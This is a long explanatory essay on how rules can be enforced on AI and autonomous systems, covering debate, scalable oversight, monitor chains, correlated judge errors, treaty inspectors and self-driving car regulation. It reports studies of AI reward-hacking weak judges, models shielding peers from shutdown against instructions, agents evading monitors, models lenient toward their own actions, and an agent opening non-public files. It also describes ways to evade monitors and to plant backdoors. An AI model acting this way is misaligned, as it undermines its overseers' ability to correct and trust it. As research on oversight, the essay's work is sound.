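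Critics mostly object to the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals to model biology in this way would require something like a thousand years of progress. Even a complete theory would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Großmann adds that some relevant facts may not exist yet. His example is an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. The work is harmless by current knowledge, but a new pathogen that relies on similar binding may later emerge.

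Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this. They ask for a world model that covers all relevant effects and, where possible, errs on the side of caution, much as the following-distance formula assumes that the car in front may brake hard. This works well when caution requires only a few extra metres of road, but an AI checked against a cautious model of an entire economy would probably be allowed to do almost nothing.

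*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current techniques could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, although it supported more research. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has narrowed its own attempt to provide such assurance. In 2024, its Safeguarded AI programme aimed to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies it.

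In November 2025 ARIA abandoned the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. His successor, Ammann, reports in her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA moved £18 million from that work to mathematical tools. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

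The programme, which ends in late 2027, is now focusing first on cybersecurity. This is a sensible place to start because the rule that nobody may enter a computer without valid credentials is fairly easy to state formally. There is also precedent, since verified software, including an operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers in an earlier American project, even on a helicopter with a crew.

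For machines such as power grids, Ammann hopes to use certificates that AI finds and a simpler program checks. The classic certificate is a formula that behaves like energy. A ball that rolls in a bowl and keeps losing energy must settle at the bottom, whatever path it takes. If an AI can find such a formula for a grid and its controller, the checker only needs to confirm that the formula's value always falls, without tracing every possible path. Ammann acknowledges that trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. An outsider also needs a reason to believe that the proof applies to the system actually in use.

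### Judging answers that have no proof

No proof can settle whether an email is misleading or a medical recommendation is careful. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for weaker judges, human or AI, to supervise more capable systems. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people could consult an unreliable chatbot while answering difficult questions. These people did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did without it.

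The method with the most developed theory is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems compete to convince a judge of opposing answers. Each debater is meant to expose any flaw in its opponent's case that the judge would otherwise miss.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the value at the halfway point. If they agree on it, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. Each question halves the disputed stretch, so after about twenty questions a single step remains, which the judge can check by hand. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge can reach the right verdict by inspecting a very small part of a debate's transcript, even for complex questions.

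Real arguments rarely divide so neatly. A dishonest debater can make a long argument in which every step seems plausible, and its opponent may detect that the conclusion is false but be unable to locate the error. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Debate also depends on the two systems competing, but they could instead work together to mislead the judge.

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge may be able to ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy resembles ordinary use, where a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. By 2024, results were mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see, though this may show only that debate brings out evidence. It helped much less when the judge already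 had all the information.

### How oversight fares as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much a gap in capability matters. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini". They rated players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

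where $E_H$ and $E_G$ are the ratings of the Houdini and the Guard at that game. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or 9.1%. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the Houdini's *general* rating is 400 points higher.

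| Game | What the Guard must do | Who gains from greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a secret killer among them | Both, but Guards gain more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | Mainly the Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | Both, but Houdinis gain more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Mainly the Guard | 9.4% |

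Debate looks like the exception only because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In all four games, the estimates generally fall as the gap widens.

These estimates are for *nested oversight* with the best number of steps. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, would succeed only 59% of the time.

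The results support premise 5 less than the low percentages suggest. In the debate and escape games, more capable Houdinis were hardly any harder to stop, while more capable Guards did better. So a monitor needed some ability, but it did not clearly need to match its opponent's. In the backdoor game, more capable models succeeded more often mainly because their altered programs worked more often. Among the backdoors that worked, those written by more capable models were no better hidden. Even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. The 10% figure comes from lines fitted to the results, not from a count of games.

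The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. Engels and colleagues told models to behave deceptively, and instructed deception may not resemble deception that a model learns by itself.

### Weak judges in 2026

An AI judge can train a model to outperform the judge itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a smaller model judged its solutions correct. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model solved 72.6%, or 74.7% when the training also included a critic that criticized each solution. With rewards based on the true answers, it solved 77.3%.

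Without the critic, however, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. In early trials, the critic also exploited the judge. It wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its attacks to 150 words, which also restricts honest criticism.

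*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In one pair, the judge solved 12.5% of the puzzles itself and the stronger model solved 62.5%. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate helped in three of the five pairs, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

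In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. One critique was about as useful as a longer exchange. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because a capable system still has to find the flaw. The judge can be weaker, and need not trust the critic, if the critic points to something the judge can check, such as an input on which the code fails.

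*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also reports that debate helped people. Non-experts judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve with a single consultant. The accuracy of weighted votes among several judges rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Even after these gains, individual judges were wrong 42% of the time and weighted votes 35% of the time, which makes them a poor basis for enforcement.

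Debate had mixed results with the AI judges in that study. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may have been due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI consultants work through their disagreement together instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges slightly worse. Cooperation is risky because two consultants that share an error will agree on it.

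### When checking is harder than doing

Some critics reject the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), AI safety researcher John Wentworth says people get this intuition from puzzles and equations, which belong to a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can tell for every program whether it halts.

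Hidden flaws are a more practical example. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that a model can contain a planted backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the input that triggers it. Großmann reports that researchers have constructed language models for which no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that AI agents have got past monitors in experiments.

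Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody could tell from a very powerful AI's proposal whether the consequences would be good, because the proposal would act through parts of the world that people do not fully understand. For example, if an AI recommended that a laboratory make a new protein, chemists could confirm that the laboratory had made the right molecule and still not know whether it would be harmless or deadly once released.

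Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluation is easier than generation for most tasks people care about. Readers can recognise good research they could not have done, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. Wentworth doubts the analogy with products, because buyers notice only some of the defects. His example is a popular air conditioner design that draws warm air into the house from outside, which many satisfied owners never realise. Research that nobody can replicate and bugs that reviewers miss for years are similar cases. Leike's examples therefore mostly show that people can recognise quality when it is visible.

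A better answer to Wentworth is that a regulator can refuse whatever it cannot check, as it can with undecidable questions. It can demand programs with a step limit, code with a proof, or answers with evidence that a critic has failed to refute. It can also exclude hidden backdoors by admitting only software with a proof that it has none, but developers cannot currently supply such proofs for large neural networks.

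The answer works less well against Yudkowsky's argument. A second AI might be able to criticise the protein plan, but it can help a weaker judge only by pointing to evidence the judge understands, and there may be none until somebody makes the protein. Testing in small steps would provide evidence about some plans, but not about those that do all their harm at once. A more capable monitor would help with those plans if people had reason to trust it. Without one, a cautious authority can refuse the plan and lose whatever good it would have done, but another country might still carry it out.

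## Who checks the monitor

An AI monitor is itself an autonomous system. It may keep learning, and it may be as opaque as the system it checks. If an AI must watch every AI for these reasons, another AI must watch the monitor, and so on without end. This regress is premise 6 of the argument for AI monitors.

The Roman poet Juvenal raised the same difficulty about the guards a husband hires to watch his wife. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) observes that enforcement would be impossible if it required an endless chain of guards. Yet societies enforce many rules fairly well, so they must manage with a finite number of guards. A chain of monitors could end with a person or a device too simple to need a guard, or the monitors could check one another in a loop.

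### A person with the final say

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis put a person at the end of the chain of monitors because, they argue, the people who build and use AI will be held responsible for it. That person can't review a billion decisions to find the monitor's mistakes, but she can plant violations and measure how often the monitor catches them.

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to check the till against the bills every night. If she pays a bonus for each mismatch he reports, he will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he says, he has no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till, and she pays Bob only when his report matches what she did. Airport authorities similarly test baggage inspectors by adding images of bombs to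 their screens.

Suppose counting takes Bob $10 worth of effort and Ann takes money one night in ten. Under Rahman's formula, she pays him $11.11 for a correct "no mismatch" and $100 for a correct "mismatch". If Bob counts, he earns $20 a night on average, or $10 after subtracting his effort. If he says "no mismatch" every night without counting, he also averages $10, so slightly higher payments are enough to make counting his best choice. The reward for passing a test has to be larger when tests are rarer.

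The owner of an AI monitor can test it by mixing planted breaches into its work, and replace it if it misses too many. If the monitor catches 285 of 300 planted breaches, it probably misses between 3% and 8% of breaches of that kind. The owner can estimate this without understanding how the monitor works.

Rahman also has an answer to the regress. Even if a monitor departed from its instructions in a way that no test could detect, it would still catch the worker's breaches, because its behaviour would be statistically indistinguishable from proper monitoring, whatever the worker did.

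Testing the monitor with planted breaches works only if the tests cover everything the worker might do. A person can plant only the breaches she can think of, and a more capable system may find others. The tests also fail if the monitor can recognise them, as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests, or if the worker can tell the monitor which breaches are planted. Rahman acknowledges that his contract is vulnerable to this kind of collusion.

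### Monitors that need no monitor

Some enforcement needs no human guard. Hurwicz's example is a device in a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by an unauthorised exit. Nobody can bribe it. In computing, the equivalent is a program short enough for people to check completely, such as a filter that compares web addresses with a list, or the 300-line proof checker for Metamath. The chain of monitors checking monitors then ends after one step, as long as nobody can swap the program for another. But a program that short cannot tell whether an email is deceptive.

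Engineers can still restrict a complicated monitor by running it inside a short, simple program. For example, an AI monitor could read each email that an agent wants to send and answer "send" or "hold", while the program ignores any other output and keeps the monitor off the network. The monitor could not leak the emails or send any itself, but it may still give wrong answers, so its owner would need to plant test emails to estimate how often it does.

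### A circle of guards

Hurwicz also describes a finite circle in which guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. He says the circle works if being watched is enough to make a guard behave truthfully. This assumes much of what needs to be shown, because guards may prefer to look away.

Suppose the three guards could each steal $100 from the treasure, a guard who is reported loses a job worth $500, and reporting a theft earns $50. If the other two are honest, a guard who steals can expect to lose the $500, so he does better by staying honest. If the other two are already stealing, he gains $100 by joining them and only $50 by reporting them. Each guard therefore does best by doing what the other two do, so both honesty and theft can persist. Hurwicz similarly says that a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying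 the law if everyone else breaks it.

One way to break up a dishonest circle is to raise the reward for reporting above $100. American competition law does something similar by giving immunity to the first firm in a cartel that confesses. Another way is to bring in somebody who gains from exposing the guards. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation, which helped their careers and protected them from blame. Voters can also act as this outside check by removing officials who tolerate corruption. Hurwicz also believes that some guards, whom he calls "intervenors", are honest on principle and have enough influence to restrain the rest.

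Recent experiments cast doubt on the assumption that AI monitors have no interests of their own, even though they have no careers to protect and don't take cash bribes. The Etzionis' case for trusting AI guardians relied on that assumption. If guardians had no interests of their own, a circle of them would have nothing to gain from overlooking violations.

### Models that shield other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether models would protect another model from being shut down without being asked. The experimenters told them only about past dealings with the other model. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected it by acting against their instructions. They did so more often when the other model had been cooperative, but they also did so when it had not been.

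The cause is unknown, but the researchers suggested that the models may reproduce human patterns of protecting others or have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). The experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the rates may not apply to monitors in use today. The results are still a reason to keep a monitor from learning about its past dealings with the system it checks.

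Models can also be lenient towards their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when the conversation presented it as something they had done earlier. The bias appeared in all ten models, though not in every setting. It was much weaker or absent when another model or a person had produced the action. This favours a separate monitor that starts with a fresh conversation. It also complicates testing, because an agent that reviews its own work may do well on planted examples taken from other sources and still approve its own mistakes.

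### Three monitors with one blind spot

Several honest monitors are much better than one only if they miss different things. Suppose that three monitors each miss 5% of breaches, and that any one of them can raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a given breach is

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125,$$

or about 0.01%. Out of 10,000 breaches, about one gets past all three.

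Now suppose that 3% of breaches are of a kind that none of the three can recognise. Each monitor still misses 5% in total, so it must miss about 2.06% of the remaining breaches. The chance that all three miss a breach is now

$$0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.0206^3 \approx 0.03.$$

About 300 of the 10,000 breaches go undetected. A hundred more monitors with the same blind spot would catch none of them. A system that looked for the blind spot could do much more damage, because it could limit itself to breaches the monitors miss.

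Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. In the example with the blind spot, the correlation between any two monitors is 0.59. If $n$ monitors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide roughly as much statistical information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the three monitors here, this is about 1.4.

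Real models are about as bad. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two answers to a prompt. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Together, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from three different companies.

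Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

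Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

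Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small, less accurate models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. This weakens the case for very capable monitors, but the mixed group's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three best models (91.5% versus 93.3%).

Majority voting may be the wrong rule for monitors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Letting any monitor trigger an alarm would catch violations that only one detects, but it would also add up their false alarms. If three monitors each wrongly flag 1% of lawful actions, independently, together they flag about 3%. For a company whose agents take a billion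 lawful actions a month, that is about 30 million false alarms a month.

These studies measured mistakes on test questions rather than missed breaches by AI agents, so the exact correlations may not carry over. But they are strong evidence against assuming that monitors make independent mistakes merely because different companies built them.

### Whose monitor it is

Rival states must also both accept the monitor. China would suspect an American monitor in its data centres of copying secrets, while the United States would suspect a Chinese one of approving everything. President Trump nevertheless told the UN in September 2025 that his country would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the ban on biological weapons. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, such a system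 could help members compare and interpret information, but could not create inspections they have not agreed to.

Rivals have usually preferred to check each other's compliance themselves. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements with more than two parties, they did so only about half the time, and otherwise relied on a body set up by the treaty or on an existing organisation.

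The AI equivalent is for two rival states to each run their own monitor on the same evidence. Neither state then has to trust the other's monitor, but each has to let that monitor read its records. The two monitors may also have the same blind spots, since Kohli's nine models included two Chinese ones.

The states could instead build a monitor together. Their engineers could agree on its training data and watch the training. But each state would have to share some of its expertise with a rival, and either could try to plant a backdoor that makes the monitor approve a breach whenever a secret signal is present. The other side might never find it. A model made public before anyone proposed the treaty might be safer, because its makers had less reason to plant such a backdoor.

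If the monitor's code and *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training) are open, every state can run its own copy, including states that could not have built one. They can test it for as long as they like and confirm that it gives the same verdict on the same evidence. But open weights do not rule out backdoors. A cheating state can also use its copy to search for a breach that the monitor approves, much as the robot in van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's proof exploits the observer's module. Harack (2026) gives a related reason in *AI Verification* to keep tests secret, since a party that knows them can prepare to pass them while still breaking the rule's intent. Publishing the monitor but keeping the tests and the choice of samples secret would help, but it would not stop a state that has already found a breach the monitor misses.

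### Inspectors that forget

A human inspector who visits a rival's laboratory remembers what he saw. Harack points out that a program can be designed to keep and transmit nothing beyond the agreed result, and that all sides can inspect its code first. An AI inspector could therefore see far more than a state would show a foreign person. A draft design by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests how this might work between hostile states. With an AI as the evaluator, the steps would be:

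1. The inspected state keeps records of its AI work and gives the other side only their hashes.
2. The other side picks some hashes at random. The inspected state brings the matching records into a sealed computer room, where the hashes reveal any alteration.
3. The AI inspector reads the records and gives a verdict in an agreed form, such as "complies" or "does not comply".
4. Both sides check that only the verdict leaves the room, and then they wipe the computers' memory, including the inspector.

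Both sides would also need to trust the room's computers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), that trust would be hard to achieve with existing chips.

Parts of this already work between organisations that are not enemies. Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data without revealing the data to one another. He doubts that the commercial technology for such computations could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

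Limiting the inspector to yes-or-no verdicts is the best protection against spying. A dishonest inspector could try to leak secrets through its pattern of verdicts, but each verdict carries at most one bit. At 10,000 verdicts a day, leaking a model whose weights fill a terabyte would take more than two million years. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would take only 256 verdicts. The inspected state could run another copy of the inspector on the same records to catch false verdicts given to leak secrets.

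It is harder to be sure that the verdict is right. Reading an AI inspector's code does not show how well the inspector judges, because its judgement depends on weights that nobody can read as they would read code. The inspected state also writes the records, so it can include text meant to mislead the inspector. Once the inspector is gone, nobody can question it about a disputed finding, although the states can repeat the inspection if the records survive.

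False alarms would be a problem too. An inspector that checked 10,000 records a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would accuse an honest state ten times a day, and a dishonest state could dismiss real breaches as false alarms. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the normal rate of false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate any alarms beyond it.

A more capable AI inspector might make fewer mistakes and be harder to mislead. But rival states are more likely to accept a model that both have studied for years, and that model would probably be older and weaker than the systems it inspects. The inspected state could then use its newest AI to look for ways to break the rules without the inspector detecting it.

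## Enforcing rules through makers and operators

Medicines agencies license drug makers, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects and withdraw dangerous drugs, all without watching patients take their pills. An authority can regulate autonomous systems in much the same way, by making a company answerable for every machine it sells or runs. The company has the source code, logs and engineers, and it has a reason to use them because it could otherwise lose its licence or have to pay victims.

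Under this approach, the authority no longer has to understand each machine. That weakens premise 3 of the argument for AI monitors, the claim that people and ordinary software cannot check compliance. But the approach assumes that the company knows what its machines do, will tell the authority, and has something to lose.

### What the maker of a self-driving car has to show

The Etzionis asked whom a policeman should cite when nobody is driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. Under the Act, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for offences such as speeding that occur while the car is driving itself.

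On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted worldwide rules for fully self-driving vehicles. Makers must provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These standards are about as open-ended as "drive with due care". Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The forum did not try to turn the standards into a formula, unlike the engineers who did so for following distance.

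A maker that claims its cars do not endanger road workers might divide this into smaller claims: the cars recognise cones, keep out of closed lanes, and stop safely if they enter one. Each claim needs its own evidence, which an official can question without knowing how to write driving software. If a car later drives past a row of cones, everyone knows which claim was wrong.

The maker must also let auditors examine its safety management, meaning its procedures for finding hazards and deciding whether software is ready for release. It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The simulator must meet standards too, because a dangerous car could pass a test in which the simulated pedestrians are unrealistically careful. Once the vehicles are in use, they must record safety data, and the maker must monitor their performance and report on it. The rules cover buses and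 lorries as well as cars, but not driver-assistance systems such as the one Tesla sells in Europe.

Road tests are too short to replace the rest of this evidence. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a car maker must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. If a particular failure doesn't occur in 50,000 miles, the arithmetic used for sampling a log shows with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about once in 17,000 miles. Fatal crashes are far rarer than that. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that it kills no more people per mile than American drivers do.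 An authority that approves a car before its fleet has driven that far is relying heavily on the maker's argument and on what it will learn after approval.

No country applies the UN regulation yet. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle standards six months to object. The regulation will then take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13) have objected, and it will not bind any party that objects.

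A carmaker that gets approval from one member of the 1958 agreement can sell the car in the others without further controls, so each member depends on the authority the maker chose. In the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the authorities' powers also applied to countries that receive approved cars. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

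The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement but voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Canada must still write its own rules (Electric Autonomy, *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026), and China has prepared a more detailed national version. The main car markets therefore agree on what a maker should show, but not on who should judge it. This is progress on premise 7, the demand that enforcement hold in every country, although it took about ten years and concerned a product that most governments already regulated.

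### Tickets for a company

In late 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, after it made an illegal U-turn. They could not ticket it because their citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'", according to their post quoted in Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*.

Since 1 July 2026, a Californian officer who sees such a violation has been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the manufacturer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets out the procedure in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, hands it to a company representative or sends it to the company. The manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked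 the driving as dangerous. If it doesn't, it may lose its permit.

The notice carries no fine. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Popular Science that the notice is an indirect mechanism, without the fines and license points that human drivers face. The DMV instead considers the notices when it decides whether a company keeps its permit. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compares this with the regulation of power plants, which may lose their permits if they pollute too much.

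Waymo's parking tickets suggest that the omission of fines may not matter much. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that the company received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, which cost it $957,008, or about $115 each. The monthly number rose from roughly 350 in 2025 to over 600 in 2026, although a growing fleet may explain some of the increase. If wardens catch one illegal stop in ten, each stop costs an average of $11.50, which a taxi company could reasonably treat as a business expense.

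A permit is worth far more. Under California's new regulations, the DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast or in what weather its cars may drive, without closing the whole business. Local emergency officials can declare an area closed, and the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. One message reaches the entire fleet, whereas police have no way to reach all human drivers at once.

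### Waymo on the freeway

California used these powers against Waymo in November 2026. The company had taken its taxis off freeways in May because some had driven into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 of them, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update. Freeway service resumed later in the year.

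On 5 November three Waymo taxis entered a closed part of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. The company then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where an officer directs traffic.

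The DMV acted within six days of the Burlingame incident, without first having to find out why the software had misread the closure. Waymo must work that out, and the ban lasts until the company demonstrates a fix. Bystanders could recognise these breaches, and a video of the Interstate 280 incident circulated widely. Much of the checking that AI does takes place inside the company. Waymo has described using AI models to simulate traffic and to identify poor driving in its records.

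It is much harder to tell whether a repair has worked. The November incidents happened after Waymo had tried to fix the same problem. Waymo had similar trouble with school buses. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 taxis for illegally passing them while children were getting on or off. In November 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the new software had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

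A regulator with better simulations might have found these faults before the cars returned to the road. AI could help build those simulations, for example by inventing unusual road closures, without having to drive better than Waymo's software. Without such tests, the cars are in effect tested on public roads. California could accept learning from the closed-lane incidents because they caused no reported collisions or injuries, but it could not accept learning this way if the harm were irreparable.

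Accident reports also need careful reading. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) counts 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California between January and 19 November, of which 536 involved a Waymo. This mostly reflects how many of the state's driverless cars belong to Waymo. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that in Los Angeles County, the taxi was standing still in 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in 2026 by early October. The newspaper's analysis of federal data, published in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), also found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. California's new rules require makers to report their mileage, so the DMV can calculate such rates itself.

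All these figures come from the company. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise later admitted sending a false report to NHTSA and paid a $500,000 fine. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The suspension clearly hurt Cruise more than the fine did, but the DMV found out about the dragging only because somebody else had the evidence. Outside measurements also exposed Volkswagen's deception.

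### Companies that make general-purpose models

Bystanders can see when a driverless taxi is on the wrong side of a row of cones. A general-purpose AI model does many kinds of work for millions of users, mostly in private, so its regulators can expect much less help from bystanders and depend more on its maker.

The European Commission has had powers to enforce the EU AI Act against makers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The Act places the heaviest duties on makers of models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does so. These makers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require the maker to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover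 or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

As with cars, the maker does most of the checking, and the authority checks the maker's work. The Commission's experts don't need to be better than the model at its tasks to notice that a company skipped a test. When they evaluate a model themselves, they may need AI to read its many answers, and a model that recognises it is being evaluated may behave better than usual.

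A weakness of the duty to report incidents is that the victim may have to wait for the company to notice what its agent did and report it. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A website's logs can show that somebody opened a file, but they usually record a network address and not which company's agent was behind it. The company's own records can link the access to its agent.

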